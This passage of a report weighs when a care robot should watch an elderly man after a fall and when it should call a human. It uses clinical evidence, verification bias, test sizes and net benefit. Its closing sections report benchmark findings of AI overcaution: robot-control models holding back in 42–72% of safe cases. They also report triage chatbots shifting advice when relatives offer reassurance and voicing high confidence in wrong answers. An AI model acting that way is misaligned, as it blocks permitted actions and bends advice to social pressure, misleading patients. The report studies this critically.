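None of these weaknesses suggests that watching is dangerous. Singh and colleagues found no difference in missed injuries, and neither of the two American studies found an important injury missed during watching. Nigrovic and Kuppermann also describe a study of 17,692 children in Calgary with minor head injuries. None of those who seemed normal at first turned out to have a bleed in the skull more than six hours after the injury. Nigrovic and Kuppermann recommend watching for about four to six hours from the injury. NICE sets a minimum of four hours for children with one risk factor from its list, and recommends a scan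 within an hour if they vomit again, become abnormally drowsy again or score below 15.

A robot should not apply the figure for children to a 78-year-old man, because a subdural bleed can take far longer than six hours to cause symptoms.

### Delayed bleeding on blood thinners

Scandinavian guidelines recommend that hospitals watch people on anticoagulants for 24 hours after a head injury, even if the first scan is clear. Several recent studies have tested whether this is worthwhile.

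*Incidence and risk factors for delayed intracranial hemorrhage after mild brain injury* (Capsoni, Carpani and colleagues, 2025) covers three Italian hospitals that scanned such patients again after 12 to 24 hours. *Is a Repeat Head CT Scan Necessary After an Initial Negative Scan* (Talhami, Khader and Salameh, 2026) covers repeat scans at a hospital in Jerusalem. *No delayed intracranial hemorrhage in head injury patients on oral anticoagulants* (Bahr, Visnes and Brommeland, 2026) follows patients at a Norwegian hospital that had dropped the 24-hour watch and sent 68% of them straight home.

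| Study | Patients with a clear first scan | Second scan | Delayed bleeds | Needed neurosurgery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capsoni and colleagues | 1,596 | Everyone | 33 (2.1%) | 0 |
| Talhami and colleagues | 421 | Everyone | 5 (1.2%) | 1 |
| Bahr and colleagues | 215 | Two patients who came back with symptoms | 0 | 0 |

The Norwegian study's result of zero is consistent with the other two results. The study would have missed small bleeds without symptoms, and with only 215 patients, the true rate could be as high as 1.7%. Estimates elsewhere vary even more. *Traumatic Brain Injury in Patients under Anticoagulant Therapy* cites rates from 0.5% to 13% and attributes the variation partly to poor study methods.

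In Capsoni and colleagues' data, watching for symptoms would also have found few of the delayed bleeds. New symptoms during observation raised the odds of a delayed bleed about fivefold, but only about 23 patients had any. The published odds ratio is consistent with two of those patients having a bleed, which would leave 31 of the 33 bleeds with no new symptom. A robot watching these patients would then have caught about 6% of the bleeds, far below the 80% assumed for the man and below the 19% needed to make watching worthwhile.

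That comparison is too harsh, because nobody in the study needed neurosurgery or died of a bleed within 30 days. Finding the silent bleeds sooner might have achieved little, so they should not count as 49 units each. The Jerusalem patient who did need neurosurgery is more worrying. He was 78, took an anticoagulant and scored 15 when he arrived.

A 24-hour watch may also be too short to catch a delayed bleed. *The prevalence of clinically relevant delayed intracranial hemorrhage in head trauma patients* found that fewer than one in a thousand patients on anticoagulants had a delayed bleed that mattered clinically, and that doctors diagnosed these bleeds four and seven days after the first visit.

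Bahr and colleagues put a day of inpatient care in Norway at €2,216 and warn that even a short stay can lead to falls and delirium in frail people. A robot could avoid much of this expense and risk by watching the man in his own room rather than having him observed in hospital.

But every patient in these studies had already had a scan, and the person the robot is watching has not. In the Norwegian group, 17 of 232 people on anticoagulants had known injuries inside the skull, and the first scan found all of them before observation began. The low rates of delayed bleeding support sending people home after a clear scan, but they don't show that it is safe for a robot to watch someone instead of getting them a scan.

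### What care-home staff check after a fall

A care robot would often hand its patient over to care-home staff, whose checks vary. *Staff's insights into fall prevention solutions in long-term care facilities* asked staff what they do when a resident falls on their shift, and 131 described their practice.

| Action | Staff who mentioned it |
|---|---|
| Check for injuries | 72 (55%) |
| Call for help | 56 (43%) |
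| Do a neurological assessment | 31 (24%) |
| Take vital signs | 21 (16%) |
| Call an ambulance if needed | 19 (15%) |

Staff may do things they forgot to write down, so these are not measurements of what happens after a fall. Still, 19 of the 37 nurses mentioned a neurological assessment, compared with only 2 of the 51 healthcare assistants. If an assistant is the only person awake at 3 a.m., the robot's message should include the signs to look for and when to ring a nurse or an ambulance.

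Outside clinicians can help assess a person who has fallen. *Reducing Post‐Fall Emergency Department Transfer From Residential Aged Care Homes* describes a team that used telephone screening for residents of 108 homes who had fallen in the past 24 hours. The team had a senior nurse and a doctor who could visit. A robot's timed record of its checks would be useful to such a team. *Ambulance responses to older adults who have fallen*, a review of nine studies, found that crews took fewer people to hospital when they had decision tools or referral routes designed for falls, but that many paramedics did not take them up.

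### What a robot needs before it may watch

A robot should choose watching only if it can stay for the whole period, wake the man, detect the named signs, and hand over to a human who can act. If it cannot do all four, the choice is between calling and dismissing, and the 2% threshold applies again.

Detecting the signs is the hardest of the four. The tests in this table are inferences from NICE's list, and nobody has tried them together on a robot.

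| Sign | What the robot could do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal behaviour | Compare him with its record of how he usually acts | Needs a record from before the fall |
| Falling coma score | Ask him to open his eyes, give the date and squeeze its hand | Cannot safely test how he responds to pain |
| Headache or vomiting | Ask him, and listen | He may play down the headache |
| Unequal pupils | Shine a light and use a close camera | He has to keep still with his eyes open |
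| Weakness on one side | Ask him to smile and raise both arms | An old stroke can look the same |

The record from before the fall matters most for people with dementia, whose usual Glasgow Coma Scale score may be below 15. NICE tells staff to find out the usual score and allow for it. A robot that assumed a usual score of 15 would call for help at every check on such a person, and staff would soon learn to ignore it.

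Whether the robot can stay depends partly on who else needs it. If it has to leave after an hour to help another resident stand up, it can't commit to a six-hour watch. It also can't replace a person where the guidance asks for one. NICE says a responsible adult should stay with someone discharged from hospital with a head injury for the first 24 hours. It also lists having nobody to observe the person at home as a reason to consider sending them to hospital, and that reason still applies to a man who lives alone with a robot.

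The checks may do more harm than the 0.1 units assumed. Each of the robot's earlier checks was assumed to annoy him one-twentieth as much as a needless visit. At that rate, the eight checks in the first six hours do 0.4 units of harm. The robot should then call if his chance of injury is 3.7%, and watching is only just better than dismissing at 1.6%. Seventeen checks over a full day do 0.85 units of harm, which means watching is never the best choice.

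Having a nurse look at him once may therefore be kinder than waking him repeatedly through the night. She could also examine him and then ask the robot to watch him, so that she would learn of any later signs of injury without having to return every half-hour.

### How a watch can fail

The most obvious risk is that the robot mistakes loss of consciousness for sleep. Someone who falls at 10 p.m. has checks due every half-hour until midnight, then hourly until 4 a.m. If he is quiet and breathing steadily at 1 a.m., the robot might record that he has settled down when he is losing consciousness.

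A robot can just as easily call for help when nothing is wrong. The eye-opening part of the coma score runs from 4 to 1, and a healthy person who is asleep scores 1 if nobody tries to wake him. That three-point drop meets NICE's test for urgent reassessment, so a robot that scored him without waking him would call for help every night. It has to wake him, but he may not hear it if he has taken out his hearing aids. It could turn on the light and touch his shoulder, then call an ambulance if he still doesn't wake. The robot dog's timers of 20 to 60 seconds suit that last step, but they can't replace hours of checks.

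If the robot's battery runs out, the watch ends without anyone noticing. Losing the network connection has the same effect if the robot keeps checking but can't report what it finds. If one watch in ten stopped unnoticed, the share of injuries caught would fall from 80% to 72%, and the upper limit for watching would fall from 4.5% to about 3.9%. Before it starts, the robot should have enough charge for the whole period or another robot to take over. It should also send a short message after every check to a system that alerts the nurse if a message doesn't arrive.

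A watch can also go on indefinitely. Suppose the man has a mild headache at every check, not bad enough to trigger a call, and the robot extends the watch by an hour each time. This is another form of paralysis, because the robot keeps checking without deciding whether to call. NICE avoids this by treating failure to recover as a reason to act. It advises doctors to consider another scan if someone's coma score is still below 15 after 24 hours despite a normal first scan. The robot likewise needs a fixed end time, when it calls a human unless the man is clearly back to normal.

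How long the robot should watch depends on the injury. If it is watching someone whose arm was gripped and the pain is growing, it should call within the first hour or two because of the risk of compartment syndrome. A damaged spleen may not rupture for weeks, and no robot can reasonably keep waking someone for that long. When the watch ends, the robot should therefore give him and the staff a list of warning signs and a number to ring, as hospitals do when they send people home.

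## Checking whether the policy works

A care home that has used the robot for a year will want to know whether it calls a nurse too often or not often enough. The home can easily count the calls where the nurse found nothing wrong, but missed injuries are much harder to count because usually nobody examines the person when the robot doesn't call.

### How missed injuries stay out of the figures

Verification bias arises when researchers learn the truth mainly about the people a test flagged. Suppose a robot attends 1,000 falls like the man's, and 50 of them cause an urgent injury. Its designers meant it to call when the chance of injury is above 2%, but its estimates are too low, so it calls only when the chance is above 5%. It calls for 36 of the injured people and 250 of the uninjured ones, and leaves 714 people alone. Of the 14 injured people among those 714, 4 later reach a hospital that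 reports the injury to the home. Another 30 of the 714 happen to see a doctor, who finds them uninjured.

| | Everyone | Only people whom someone examined |
|---|---|---|
| Injured people | 50 | 40 |
| Injured people the robot called for | 36 | 36 |
| Sensitivity | 72% | 90% |
| Uninjured people | 950 | 280 |
| Uninjured people the robot left alone | 700 | 30 |
| Specificity | 74% | 11% |

The robot already misses more than a quarter of the injuries, but a maker who had only the right-hand column would conclude that it was far too cautious and raise its threshold.

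Public accident records have gaps too. Winfield and colleagues searched the US workplace safety agency's list of accidents since 1984 for the word "robot" and found 43, of which 29 were fatal. But a different US agency counted 61 robot-related deaths between 1992 and 2015 alone. A list that can leave out deaths is unlikely to include less obvious injuries, such as a slow bleed after an awkward lift.

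### Following up the people the robot left alone

The cheapest way to check for missed injuries is to phone people later. *Validation of the sensitivity of the National Emergency X-Radiography Utilization Study (NEXUS)* tested a rule for deciding who needs a head scan, but enrolled only patients who had one. To find out whether the study had missed injuries in unscanned patients, the researchers interviewed 368 of those with head injuries three months after their visit and reviewed their records. They chose that number to estimate the possible bias to within one percentage point.

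A robot maker would need a narrower margin. If 1% of the 714 people left alone were injured, the robot would have missed about 7 injuries and found 36, a miss rate of 16%. Interviews also leave out people who refuse, have died or can't remember, so the maker should report how many people it failed to reach.

The timing of the follow-up call also matters. *Profile and triage validity of trauma patients triaged green* followed up lowest-priority patients at an Indian hospital at 24 hours and again at 30 days. After a fall at home, a call at 24 hours might reveal a broken hip, and a call at 30 days might reveal a slow subdural bleed, though some of those bleeds take longer to appear.

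Hospital records can supply some of the missing information. In *Trauma triage criteria as predictors of severe injury*, Swedish registrars searched intensive care admissions, trauma call lists and emergency admissions for patients they might have missed. *Rationale and design of a cohort study evaluating triage* is a Dutch protocol for studying telephone advice on chest pain. Only patients sent on to hospital care will get a complete evaluation, so the study extends follow-up through routine medical records to catch later events.

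But hospital records can't identify an injured person who never went to hospital. *Undertriage of Pediatric Major Trauma at a Spanish Pediatric Trauma Center* found undertriage in nearly a quarter of the children with major trauma who reached the centre, and warns against comparing that figure with the American 5% limit, because the figure leaves out children who never arrived. The records can also understate injuries. Tillmann and colleagues report that their method of scoring injury severity from administrative data tends to underestimate it. They also excluded everyone whom the first hospital sent home. If a robot maker did the same, it would leave out anyone whose hidden injury both the robot and the hospital had missed.

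Random full assessments avoid most of these problems. Suppose the robot randomly picks one in seven of the 714 people it would otherwise leave alone and asks a nurse to examine them. Of those 102 people, 2 would be injured on average. Multiplying by seven gives 14 missed injuries, which is the correct total. But with only 2 injuries in the sample, the 95% interval for the robot's sensitivity would run from about 42% to about 95%.

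The maker can narrow this range by pooling data from several homes, or by sampling more people whose estimated risk is just below the threshold and weighting the results to correct for the oversampling. Staff mustn't swap a chosen resident for one who is easier to examine. A nurse can miss a slow bleed, so the people she examines still need a later phone call.

### How many injuries a test needs

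Suppose the maker wants to show with 95% confidence that its robot misses fewer than 5% of injuries. A robot that missed exactly 5% would have a 0.95ⁿ chance of catching n injuries in a row. The test is convincing when that chance is below 5%:

0.95ⁿ < 0.05, so n > ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 = 58.4

The robot therefore has to catch 59 injuries in a row. If 3.1% of events involve an injury, as in the English ambulance data, this takes about 1,900 events. The maker must also find out what happened to the people in all 1,900, including those the robot left alone. A test that allows one or two misses needs more events.

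| Misses allowed | Injured people needed | Events, if 5% involve an injury | Events, if 3.1% do | Events, if 0.1% do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 1,180 | 1,900 | 59,000 |
| 1 | 93 | 1,860 | 3,000 | 93,000 |
| 2 | 124 | 2,480 | 4,000 | 124,000 |

The maker has to choose a row before the test begins. Otherwise it could keep extending a failing test until the robot happened to pass.

To have a good chance of passing, the robot must be much better than the limit. A robot that misses only 2% of injuries has a 30% chance of catching 59 in a row. A home with 150 such falls a year would need more than 12 years to reach 1,900 falls, so the maker would have to combine data from many homes. If the maker changed the calling rule during the test, the earlier results would no longer apply to the robot in use.

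Even a perfect result can show little about how well the robot detects hidden injuries. Most of the 59 injuries might be painful broken hips. If only five were bleeds inside the skull, a robot that caught all five could still miss up to 45% of such bleeds.

### Comparing rules by net benefit

A fixed default usually misses fewer injuries but raises more false alarms, so the two error rates alone don't show which rule is better. Net benefit, which Fuller and colleagues used to compare the English triage tools, puts both errors on one scale. At a 2% threshold, 49 false alarms cancel out one injury found. In 2006, Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin introduced decision curves, which plot net benefit against the call threshold. Staff who disagree about the threshold can each use the curve to look up the net benefit at the value they prefer.

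The table compares two robots over 1,000 falls. One calls every time, and the other accurately calculates the chance of injury and calls when that chance is above the threshold. The second robot's results are invented.

| Call threshold | Injuries found by calculation | False alarms by calculation | Net benefit of calculation | Net benefit of calling every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 48 | 720 | 40.7 | 40.4 |
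| 2% | 45 | 500 | 34.8 | 30.6 |
| 5% | 36 | 250 | 22.8 | 0 |
| 10% | 25 | 110 | 12.8 | −55.6 |

A robot that never calls always scores 0. At a 1% threshold, the two robots score so similarly that the home might as well choose the simpler one. At a 5% threshold, calling every time scores no better than never calling.

The robot with the low estimates was meant to use a 2% threshold, but it found only 36 injuries and raised 250 false alarms. Its net benefit at 2% is 36 − 250/49 = 30.9, almost the same as calling every time. Poor calibration therefore removed nearly all the advantage of calculating expected harm over always calling.

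Verification bias could hide this from the robot's maker. The robot's net benefit depends only on the people it called for, whose outcomes are known. But the net benefit of calling every time also depends on the injuries the robot missed, which the maker may not know about. If the maker knew of only 40 injuries, it would calculate the net benefit of calling every time as 40 − 960/49 = 20.4 and wrongly conclude that its robot was much better.

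### Tests of AI systems that give medical advice

Few researchers have tested robots on this decision, and the robot-dog trials checked only whether the software followed its own rules. Chatbots that advise people how urgently to seek care make a related judgement.

In *Patient-Facing AI System for Symptom Guidance Using Simulated Encounters and Physician Review*, Patwardhan, Verma and colleagues (2026) tested an app from the health company Verily on 772 invented cases. A simulated patient talked to the app, and a panel of up to five doctors judged each case without seeing the app's advice. The researchers set limits in advance and required the whole 95% confidence interval to fall below each one.

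| Error | Limit | Result | 95% interval | Passed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent case sent to less urgent care | 5% | 6.9% | 4.6% to 9.8% | No |
| Nonurgent case told to manage at home | 15% | 18.4% | 14.2% to 23.2% | No |
| Case sent to more urgent care than it needed | 30% | 11.0% | 8.0% to 14.7% | Yes |

The app missed 28 of the 406 urgent cases. To pass, it could have missed no more than 11. It missed only 3 of the 312 cases that all the doctors agreed were urgent, so it must have missed 25 of the other 94, or 27%. This is discouraging for detecting hidden injuries, because doctors are likely to disagree about those too.

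The test can't measure how often the app misses a hidden injury. The doctors judged the same descriptions, so if an injury gave no sign, they would probably have called the case nonurgent, and the app would have been scored as correct for agreeing. To measure how often hidden injuries are missed, a robot maker needs to know what later happened to real people.

Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) independently tested ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health tool, in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. The tool recommended care that was not urgent enough in 33 of 64 responses to emergencies. All 33 came from two scenarios, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. It made no such errors in 128 responses about classic emergencies such as stroke.

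In the asthma case, the tool's explanation identified a warning sign but treated the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring. A robot that reasoned this way would make the same mistake with a man in a lucid interval after a head injury. In borderline cases, reassurance from family or friends raised the share of responses with changed advice from 3.3% to 13.3%, though not all the changes were towards less urgent care. But the supplement to *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* lists 39 scenarios, and none is a fall, a blow or a crash.

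The 52% error rate also depends heavily on how the question was asked. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave the four emergency descriptions to six other leading models. The models undertriaged 17% of the time with the original instructions. Given a patient-style message instead, they undertriaged 50% of the time when they replied in ordinary prose and 21% when they had to answer with a single letter. Every prose answer scored as a miss was classified as advice to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, but many of those answers also told the patient to go to hospital if a further check was worrying.

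Fraile Navarro and colleagues conclude that the original rate does not estimate how such tools behave in use, and they want tests in which the model can ask questions and get scripted answers. A robot test should allow this too. It should also record whether the robot placed the call, because "Call someone if he gets drowsy" is reasonable advice when a relative is there to follow it, but the robot may be the only one watching.

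Three other tests add warnings about how to read results:

- *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) found that the chatbots reported high confidence in all 23 of their emergency undertriage errors. A robot shouldn't use a model's stated confidence as its probability.
- *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports undertriage in 8% of high-risk breathing cases for ChatGPT-5.5, 16% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 22% for Grok 4.1. Each figure is based on 50 responses, so even a perfect score could not have shown a rate below 5% with 95% confidence.
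- *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* reports 89% accuracy, but half of its 50 cases needed emergency care. Sending everyone to hospital would have scored 50% there, while calling for everyone would score only 5% on the man's 1,000 falls.

### Tests of models that control robots

Several benchmarks test whether AI models recognise physical danger. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) built questions from the emergency-department records of about 100 US hospitals. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) used the same records for 319 written scenarios and 287 generated videos. Three leading models of 2025 named the most likely injury in the written scenarios 92.3% of the time on average. On video, accuracy fell by 27 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40 for GPT-5.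 This drop matters because a robot has to work from camera footage.

These questions are mostly about foreseeing an injury, such as a child about to swallow a pill, rather than detecting one that has already happened. Jindal and colleagues also removed scenarios on which their five human raters disagreed too much, which makes the scoring fairer but probably excludes many cases that resemble hidden injuries. The hospital records have verification bias because they omit people who stayed at home. *EMBGuard* (2026) describes a safety filter for home robots that covers falls and crushing, but this filter, too, assesses the danger of an action before the robot takes it.

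*EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the robot's choice, because calling a human is one of six possible responses in its tests on sequences of images. It also reports excessive and insufficient caution separately. In these tests, Claude Opus 5.5 carried on in 3.4% of cases that required a safety response, and held back in 42.1% of cases where carrying on was safe. Two small models that the researchers trained on safety examples never carried on wrongly, but held back in 71.9% of the safe cases.

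The 3.4% counts only cases in which the model carried on when it should not have, so it is not the share of injuries the model would miss. A robot that merely slowed down when it should have called a human would not count as too lax. The researchers also rejected generated images in which something hid a key object. They would probably have rejected an image of the man's fall, because his head was out of view.

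A more relevant test could replay real falls. The maker would collect cases in which people seemed well but doctors later found an injury, and mix them with similar cases in which follow-up found none. The robot would receive only the information it could have gathered in the first few minutes.

### Records for an investigator

After a missed injury, the records in this table would help an investigator work out whether the robot misread the event, didn't call because the risk was below its threshold, or tried to call and failed.

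| Record | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| Raw sensor data, from before the event until a human took over | Whether the sensors picked up a sign that the software ignored |
| Each estimate of the chance of injury, with the software version | Whether the estimate was too low |
| The call threshold and weights, and who last changed them | Whether someone had accepted this level of risk |
| The robot's questions and the person's exact words | Whether "I'm fine" was a denial of injury or a refusal of help |
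| Every attempted call, and when someone acknowledged it | Whether the message reached anyone |
| Instructions from staff, including cancelled calls | Whether a human overruled the robot |
| The diagnosis, and when symptoms began | Whether an earlier call could have helped |

The raw data matter because the software's log can leave out the crucial fact. In the Cruise crash, a side camera had the woman's legs in view, but the software never classified them, so a log of classified objects would not have included them.

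The robot must also keep records of falls that it judged harmless, since those are the most likely to involve a missed injury. A week is too short to keep them, because some damaged spleens rupture and some subdural bleeds cause symptoms later than that. Keeping months of bedroom video would be a serious intrusion, so the robot could save a short encrypted recording of each fall and delete the rest. Residents should agree to this in advance, and someone other than the maker should hold a copy.

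One missed injury does not prove that the rule was wrong. If the robot correctly put the man's chance of injury at 1.6% and left him alone under a 2% threshold, about one man in 60 like him would still be injured. The investigator also needs the outcomes of similar cases to check whether the robot's estimates were well calibrated.
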